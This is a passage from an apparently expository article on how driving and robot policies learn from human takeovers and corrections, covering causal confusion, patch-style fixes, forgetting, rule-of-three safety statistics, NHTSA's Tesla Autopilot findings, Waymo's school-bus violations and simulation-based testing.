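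The researchers tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games, adding the policy's previous action to its input as a stand-in for the brake light. On two control tasks, they could identify the right inputs either within tens of trial runs or from a small number of expert answers. DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other to perform as well. A few expert answers may therefore be enough to reveal a wrong rule long before ordinary retraining corrects it.

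On the Atari games, asking the expert didn't work, but trial runs still brought large improvements. The researchers suggest that agreement with an expert is an imperfect guide to how well a policy will perform. If this is also true of driving, counting how often each version causes a takeover could be more informative than copying the corrections.

The method is hard to apply to real cameras because it needs each input to represent one thing, and it performed worse when the researchers mixed the inputs together. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) drops that requirement, but its image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers, so there are 2¹⁵³⁶⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to try.

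### FlowCorrect: a deliberate patch

A robot may need only a patch if its learned rule is sound but it misses the object by a centimetre. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) freezes the original policy and trains a small add-on of about 10,000 parameters. When the robot is about to fail, a person nudges its motion with a virtual-reality controller. The add-on learns to reproduce the nudge, and a gate learns to switch it on only in situations like those the person corrected.

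The researchers tested four tasks on a real robot arm: placing a cube, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a part. Each original policy had learned from eight demonstrations. For each task, they corrected three starting positions inside the normal work area and one unusual case, ten times each. They also recorded five successful runs without corrections. The table compares the add-on with retraining the whole policy on the same data.

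| Policy | 30 normal positions | Three corrected normal positions | Corrected unusual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 3.3% | 0% |
| FlowCorrect | 65.0% | 85.8% | 77.5% |
| FlowCorrect without the gate | 54.2% | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| FlowCorrect without uncorrected runs | 55.8% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Retraining | 57.5% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Retraining without uncorrected runs | 36.7% | 90.8% | 87.5% |

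The three corrected positions appear to be among the 30. If they are, the table implies that the success rate on the 27 uncorrected positions was roughly 55% for the original policy, 63% with FlowCorrect and 54% after retraining. So retraining fixed the corrected cases but didn't help the others on average, while FlowCorrect, which is meant to be local, helped the others a little.

FlowCorrect fails in ways typical of a patch. Two nearby positions in the cube task needed nudges in different directions, and the add-on applied one of the nudges to both, so the robot succeeded in only three of ten attempts at one position. With a smaller cup than usual, the pouring robot succeeded in two of ten attempts, compared with ten of ten after retraining. The add-on had learned a shift in position, but the robot needed to relate its movement to the height of the cup.

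### Forgetting, and mixing in old data

The last row of the table shows forgetting. Retraining on corrections alone fixed most of the corrected cases but reduced success at the other 27 positions from about 55% to 31%. A network uses the same weights in many situations, and a training set of only corrections doesn't penalize changes in behaviour elsewhere. Forgetting may partly explain why direct imitation of the fleet logs made the policy slightly worse at cut-ins, and why some Tesla releases seem to improve one thing and worsen another, though neither set of results can confirm it.

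A VLA can also forget abilities it had before training on any robot data. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) describes a model that got worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube. The fine-tuning had introduced a new shortcut, in which the model relied more on visual input than on the instruction.

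The usual remedy is to mix old data with the new. When training on takeovers, Gao and colleagues draw each sample from the takeover data with probability 0.2 and from the original training data, which contains about 3.1 million frames, with probability 0.8. If there were 31,000 takeover frames and each set were sampled evenly, each takeover frame would appear 25 times as often as an original one, but four-fifths of the samples would still be ordinary driving.

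*Actions as Language* (2025) notes that finding the right proportion can take many training runs and real-world tests. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that one model's score on a test of recognising objects in images fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data, and that mixing in an equal amount of general image data didn't prevent the decline. The test asks yes-or-no questions, so a score near zero probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers, not necessarily that it could no longer recognise the objects.

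Keeping old data in the training set can preserve a wrong rule as well as a skill. Ordinary recordings fit the brake-light rule almost as well as the right one, so training on them again does little to correct it. The bookshelf demonstrations favoured the wrong rule. IWR and Sirius also keep the policy's own uncorrected actions, which could be worse still because the policy may have been following the wrong rule when it took them. FlowCorrect's results show a similar trade-off. Including the five uncorrected runs raised success at normal positions from 55.8% to 65.0% but lowered it in the unusual cases from 87.5% to 77.5%.

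### A test that separates a patch from a changed rule

Developers can tell the two apart by testing the retrained policy in new scenes where the old shortcut and the right rule disagree. For the brake-light policy, the predictions are:

| Scene | Old rule | Old rule with a patch | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected crossing, pedestrian ahead, light off | Continues | Brakes | Brakes |
| New street, pedestrian ahead, light off | Continues | Continues | Brakes |
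| New street, clear road, light on | Brakes | Brakes | Continues |

If takeovers drop at the corrected crossing, the policy may have learned either the right rule or only a patch, because it brakes there in both cases. New streets are also an inadequate test if the shortcut still works on them. The closest evidence in the takeover studies comes from Zhong and colleagues, who found improvement in unfamiliar simulated situations. This suggests that their training did more than patch individual scenes, but they didn't design those situations to make a known shortcut fail.

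Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such scenes from real recordings in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They erased a pedestrian from camera images, or darkened the images to resemble night, and measured how far the planned path moved. A policy that responds to the pedestrian should change its plan much more when the pedestrian disappears than when only the light changes. All six driving policies they tested changed their plans more, on average, when the light changed. In 787 cases, the plan made without seeing the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian. Only 15 of those plans (1.9%) moved clearly away when the pedestrian was visible. One policy rarely reached pedestrians simply because it planned to drive half as far as a human would.

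These were open-loop tests of 2.5-second paths, and in many the researchers gave the policy an invented speed because the recorded car was standing still, so the 1.9% doesn't estimate how often the policies would brake on the road. It does show that a good safety record can come from something other than responding to pedestrians.

Asking a policy to explain its driving is not a reliable way to tell whether a correction changed its learned rule. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which parts of a scene affected the car and how the car would behave if those parts changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, but across models, the quality of the answers was not significantly related to the quality of the planned paths. A policy like TakeVLA, which learns to write warnings before takeovers, could therefore write better warnings without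 a matching change in its driving.

SimLingo would be a good candidate for a before-and-after test because two groups have already retrained it on takeovers in a simulator. Researchers can add or remove a pedestrian there and see how the car continues to drive. If retraining raised the share of correct responses from 20% to 75%, as the bridge data did for Xing and colleagues' robot, 20 new scenes would usually be enough to detect the improvement. Small changes would require more scenes, and Yang and colleagues estimate that measuring a weak response to danger can require hundreds of images. Developers would also have to keep the test scenes out of later training rounds, because a policy can learn exceptions for those scenes too.

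## Failures that no takeover records

A policy can learn from a takeover only if it fails under supervision and the supervisor steps in. Suppose customers drive 100 million miles with a driving policy switched on. The policy makes one dangerous error every 10 million miles, and the drivers catch 80% of these errors. They also take over for other reasons, so that the total comes to one takeover every 100 miles. The fleet then records a million takeovers, of which eight are responses to a dangerous error. The drivers miss the other two errors, which may end in crashes.

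Finding those eight is hard. A filter like the one in the earlier example, which keeps 90% of real errors and 20% of everything else, would leave about seven of them among 200,000 takeovers. The fleet's data may also contain no example of a particular danger. If one kind of error happens once in 100 million miles, drivers will catch it 0.8 times on average over that distance, so the chance that the fleet records no takeover for it is e^−0.8, or 45%.

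### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a policy fails at random, *r* times per mile on average. The chance that it drives *n* miles without failing is e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a failure, developers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, made this calculation for road deaths. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. Strictly, those miles count only for the software version that drove them, and every retraining produces a new version.

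Supervision makes the calculation harder because drivers prevent many of the crashes. Developers have to count the policy's errors instead, and they can count only those that left some trace. If drivers catch a share *d* of the errors and the rest pass unnoticed, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). If *d* is 80%, the limit is 3.75/*n*, but in practice nobody knows *d*.

Rarity also slows down learning. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, see it as a fundamental obstacle to training safe vehicles, and Liu and Feng (2022) set out the mathematics in an earlier preprint. A network learns by changing its weights in a direction that it estimates by averaging over training samples. Suppose only a proportion ρ of the samples carries information about safety. The others cancel out on average, but they still add noise. Liu and Feng compare an average over all the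 samples with one that sets the uninformative samples to zero. Both point in the right direction in the long run, but

variance with all samples ≥ (variance with informative samples only) / ρ.

With eight useful takeovers in a million, 1/ρ is 125,000, so training on everything would take at least 125,000 times as much data to find the direction equally reliably. This assumes that routine samples are as noisy as informative ones, which Liu and Feng think is most realistic early in training. A deployed policy already handles routine driving well, so the multiple is probably smaller in practice.

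One proposed remedy is to train only on the rare events, but developers would first have to recognise them. Crashes alone would not be enough, because training the policy also requires near-misses in which the vehicle avoided a crash by itself. Takeovers supply near-misses, but ones in which the human avoided the crash.

### Takeovers that never came

Good public evidence on missed takeovers comes from an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, closed in April 2024. NHTSA analysed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for example because the data was insufficient or another driver was at fault (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

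NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could work out the timing. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in five seconds. A driver who took one second to react could have stopped before a stationary obstacle by braking at 3.75 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or began braking less than a second before impact.

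Crashes like these leave almost no human driving to imitate. At an earlier stage of the investigation, Fortune (2022) reported that Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the crash, on average. The log may therefore contain a disengagement followed by a fraction of a second of human driving. Many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, so checking for hands is a poor test of attention.

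The figures do not show how often drivers miss an error, because NHTSA started with cases that had ended in crashes. In the MIT study of Autopilot, drivers acted early enough in about nine out of ten tricky situations. Both findings can be true, because in a large fleet even a small share of missed errors can add up to hundreds of crashes.

Some drivers took over without knowing it. Turning the wheel switched off Autopilot's steering but could leave its speed control running. NHTSA's detailed sample includes 55 crashes in which the driver appears to have done this by accident, 43 of them within five seconds of the override. The log of such a crash shows a steering override, then a few seconds in which the car drifts out of its lane. Training a policy to copy corrections like this would teach it to drift, and penalising the seconds before the takeover would discourage it from staying in the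 lane.

Tesla might not receive the log. NHTSA found that the company largely got data only on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only if the car had a mobile connection and its antenna still worked. Airbags inflate in just 18% of the crashes that police record.

Logs of near-misses can mislead too. In April 2026, Electrek (2026) described a Tesla that drove through the lowered barriers of a railway crossing while running FSD. The driver pressed the accelerator to get clear, and the train passed less than two seconds later. Because the driver only accelerated, the event may not have counted as a disengagement. Training a policy to copy the driver's action would teach it to speed up over a closed crossing. In August, another driver braked when a newer version of FSD failed to stop for a train. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) counts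 this as at least the third such case the site had documented that year. This driver's log would be much more useful for training. The article doesn't establish whether Tesla had trained on the earlier cases.

Developers can find some missed takeovers without the driver's help. A trigger can save a recording of every collision, and of every moment when the time to collision falls below a limit, whether or not the driver had taken over. These recordings show where the policy failed but not what it should have done, so developers have to find a better action themselves, as Zhong and colleagues did in simulation.

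Carmakers can also try to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's December 2023 recall was meant to make its warnings more effective, and NHTSA then opened a new query to check whether the recall had worked. That query was still active when Reuters published the 2026 investigation carried by Telegraph India. NHTSA was also investigating dozens of cases in which cars using FSD had run red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, and at least nine incidents in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility.

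### Better policies, less watchful drivers

As a driving policy improves, its supervisor sees fewer errors that are reminders to pay attention. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year will see about two dangerous errors a week if the policy makes one every 100 miles, but only one every 1,000 years on average if it makes one every 10 million miles. At the lower rate, a driver's own experience gives them no reason to watch the road, yet a million such drivers would together encounter 1,000 dangerous errors a year.

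Zhu and colleagues list growing trust among the reasons why people step in late. Suppose the policy in the opening example becomes ten times safer, and the share of errors that drivers catch falls from 80% to 50%. The 50% is invented, but it shows how the two changes interact:

| Per 100 million miles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 10 | 1 |
| Errors the drivers catch | 8 | 0.5 |
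| Errors the drivers miss | 2 | 0.5 |

The roads are safer because missed errors have fallen by three-quarters. But useful takeovers have fallen to a sixteenth of their former number, and the fleet would now have to drive 1.6 billion miles to collect eight more of them.

What a company tells its customers may also affect how closely they watch the car. According to Telegraph India, Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would let drivers text while using FSD, perhaps within a month or two. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed it and still instructed drivers on its website to supervise the car.

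A company could measure drivers' attention directly. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into ordinary baggage scans to see whether the screener notices. A car could similarly display an occasional false but harmless message, such as a wrong speed limit, and record whether the driver responds. This would give a rough value for *d* in the rule of three, although noticing a message on a screen is easier than noticing that the car hasn't begun to brake.

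### What would have happened without the takeover

When a driver takes over, no one sees what the car would have done otherwise, which would have shown whether the takeover was needed. Developers try to find out afterwards with counterfactual simulation. They reconstruct the scene from the log, remove the human's actions, leave the same version of the policy in control and check whether the car hits anything. Yang, Zhou and colleagues used this method to choose their bus takeovers.

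The result depends on how other road users behave in the simulation. Suppose a pedestrian kept walking because the driver had stopped the car. If the simulated pedestrian follows the recorded path, they will walk in front of a moving car, although a real pedestrian might have jumped back. Developers can instead use a traffic model in which other road users react to the car. But if simulated drivers always brake in time, the simulation will produce too few collisions.

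Replaying recorded traffic can also hide a policy's error if another driver avoided the crash. *World Engine* (2026) describes a road test in Shanghai in which another car began to merge in front of the test vehicle. The policy failed to respond and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a replay of the recorded traffic, the other driver would abandon the lane change every time, and the policy would seem to have handled the merge well. Testing the policy with several traffic models is more reliable. If the car crashes under all of them, the takeover was probably necessary, and if the results differ, the simulation is inconclusive.

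Another option is a world model, a video-generating network like the one Tesla uses. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two published models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage from the last moments before real accidents. The models often generated futures without a collision. The paper attributes this to training data in which nearly every danger ends safely, because crashes are rare and the people recording the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. Takeover logs probably have an extreme form of the same bias, because a person stepped in each time.

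This optimism can lead a system to choose a dangerous plan. The paper proposes generating a future for each plan and scoring it. With equal weights, the score is

*R* = *S* × (*T* + *P* + *C*) / 3,

where *T*, *P* and *C* rate clearance, progress and comfort from 0 to 1, and *S* falls towards 0 if the generated video contains a collision. Suppose a car can hold its speed towards a pedestrian or brake. If the model generates no collision for either plan, holding speed might score 1 on all three ratings, while braking scores 1, 0.5 and 0.6. Holding speed wins by 1 to 0.7. If the model generates the collision and *S* drops to 0.1, holding speed scores at most 0.1 and the car brakes.

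The researchers trained their own model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and real accident video, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. They tested it on 100 accident scenes, starting between two seconds and half a second before impact, and on 150 clips without a collision. They report that it predicted the collisions more faithfully and seldom generated false ones. It also chose the better plan more reliably than Vista in 200 difficult scenes, and the method also worked on camera recordings of a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of a van. Because crashes are far more common in its training data than on the road, the model is better suited to checking whether a plan could end badly than to estimating how many of a fleet's takeovers were necessary.

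### Where drivers switch the system on

Customers choose where to use the policy, and they learn not to use it where it fails. Suppose 100 owners each pass a certain junction ten times a week, the policy fails there on one pass in ten, and each owner drives the junction manually after their first takeover. About 65 owners take over in the first week, 23 in the second, eight in the third and three in the fourth. Takeovers almost stop within a month, although the policy hasn't improved. If the owners had kept using it there, they would have taken over about 100 times a week.

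Developers can correct for this if they know how often owners use the system at each place. If owners leave it on for 5% of their passes through the junction, developers can count each of those passes 20 times. But those owners may be unusually tolerant, or may use the system only when the junction is quiet. If nobody uses the system there, there are no passes to reweight.

Drivers also turn systems on in conditions where they shouldn't. NHTSA's analysis included 145 crashes in which a Tesla left the road in slippery conditions, and the agency notes that drivers were using the system against Tesla's recommendations. A fleet's logs can therefore contain conditions that the developers never meant the policy to handle, even if they lack ordinary junctions.

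Safety drivers reduce the problem because a company can tell them to leave the system on. Shadow mode also helps because it covers the stretches that owners drive manually. Engineers can also learn from where owners switch the system off. If hundreds do so just before the same junction, engineers have good reason to examine that junction, even if some of those owners enjoy driving that stretch.

### Cars with nobody to take over

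Once a company removes the safety driver, takeovers from inside the car stop, and other people have to notice the mistakes. School Transportation News reported that Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses from 2024. The cameras record vehicles that pass a stopped bus while children are getting on or off, which is illegal in Texas. In the 2025–26 school year, some of those vehicles were Waymo's driverless cars. A letter from the district, published by NHTSA, listed 19 violations by Waymo cars, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

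A safety driver would probably have taken over in many of these cases, but an engineer searching the car's logs for collisions or hard braking could easily miss them. There was often no crash, and Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect in which a car could slow down or stop for the bus and then drive past it.

After Waymo assured the district on 5 November 2025 that it had updated the software, the district counted five more violations. In December the company announced a recall. It said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Early that month, the district provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three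 more violations followed.

Such a test can establish little. If each of the two cars had passed a bus every eight minutes, they would have made 60 passes in four hours. Even if all 60 had gone well, by the rule of three the cars could still have been failing at one bus in 20.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If schools were open for 20 of those weeks, the earlier rate would have produced about 30 violations in Austin alone. By the rule of three, no violations in 20 weeks would put the rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the earlier rate. That is strong evidence of improvement if the cameras, the number of cars and the practice of issuing citations stayed the same. The November 2025 update may have failed and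 a later one worked.

Driverless cars can still ask remote assistants for advice, and these requests are a useful source of data. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked whether the bus had its signals on. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This account is preliminary, and the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, had not yet determined the probable cause. The assistant's answer was wrong, but School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline.

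Developers can see from the request where the car was unsure, and they could use the answer as a training label. In this case the car was right to stop, so training on the label would have made it less likely to stop next time. A second assistant could check a sample of the answers, or a larger network could review the recordings later. But remote requests do not reveal cases where the car is confidently wrong, because it never asks for help.

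Outside observers can find some of these failures, but only where someone has a reason to watch. Austin had cameras in place because human drivers illegally pass school buses too. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in the district that year, nearly all by human drivers. Few other driving mistakes have dedicated cameras.

### Making dangerous scenes from ordinary logs

World Engine looks for failures in recordings of ordinary driving, so it doesn't need a takeover:

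1. Developers train a policy to imitate recorded human driving.
2. They simulate its plan in each recorded scene, with the other road users following their recorded paths. If the car hits something or leaves the road, they keep the scene.
3. They reconstruct the scene in 3D, as Ren and colleagues did.
4. A learned traffic model creates variations, for example by making a neighbouring car cut in.
5. The policy practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning. Rewards cover safety, comfort and progress, and a penalty discourages large changes from the original policy.

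Step 2 selects the scene because this particular policy would have failed there, although the human who recorded it may have driven through without difficulty.

The researchers tested the method on rare, dangerous scenes from the public dataset nuPlan. Success meant driving for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training | Success | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
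| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Rare synthetic scenes, replayed | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Rare scenes in which the policy drives | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| The same with varied traffic (World Engine) | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Training on the rare recordings raised the policy's open-loop score on such scenes from 47.1 to 59.2 but did not help it drive through them. Replaying synthetic scenes improved success almost as much as the full method, but the car made much less progress, so it probably avoided some collisions by holding back. The paper estimates that World Engine's gain is comparable to collecting at least ten times as much ordinary driving data, but this estimate extends a trend well beyond the amount of data the researchers had.

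They also applied the method to Huawei's production driving system, whose policy was trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% over 643 test cases, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%. The retrained policy then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a disengagement, while the original policy needed one intervention.

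The simulated results are encouraging, but the road test provides almost no evidence about the failure rate. If the policy still needed one intervention every 200 kilometres on average, it would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without one. By the rule of three, the result is compatible with a rate as high as one intervention every 67 kilometres.

Repeating the process may also be difficult, because several rounds tended to destabilise the smaller policy the researchers used on nuPlan. They suspect it had too little capacity to absorb the corrections without disrupting what it had already learned, and leave open whether larger models would be more stable.

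### Events nobody thought of

*World Engine* acknowledges that its search cannot find a kind of danger that no vehicle has recorded. Its simulated images also become less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded path, and its traffic model is weaker for pedestrians and cyclists.

The Austin violations show another gap. The search keeps only scenes in which the policy hits something or leaves the road, so it would discard a scene in which the policy drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone, even if the fleet had recorded that scene thousands of times. The difficult part of fixing this is realising that a rule about school buses is missing. Once someone adds the rule, software can go through the old recordings and test the policy at every stopped bus.

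It is unrealistic to write down every driving rule in advance. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether this is correct depends on how much danger it creates for others. The paper instead proposes estimating the probability that a measure such as time to collision falls below a safe limit in normal traffic.

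Simulators can estimate such small probabilities efficiently by importance sampling. They generate dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality, then give each one a correspondingly small weight. Liu and Feng warn that the estimates can become exponentially noisier as the number of variables grows, which is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few road users.

The estimate also covers only the traffic the developers have modelled. Suppose the estimated rate of serious failures is one per 100 million miles, but the simulator omits an event that happens once every 10 million miles and always causes the policy to fail seriously. The true rate is then 11 times the estimate, and running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

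Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how likely the next case is to be of a new kind. The probability is roughly the share of past cases that were the only one of their kind. If six of the eight useful takeovers in the opening example were one of a kind, there is about a 75% chance that the next will be new as well. This is very rough with only eight cases, and it depends on how finely the developers divide failures into kinds. A new kind of event also does not always cause a failure, since a policy that has learned to slow down early for one strange obstacle may do so for another. But the estimate includes only errors that somebody caught, so if nobody intervened, a car could pass stopped school buses for months without changing the estimate.
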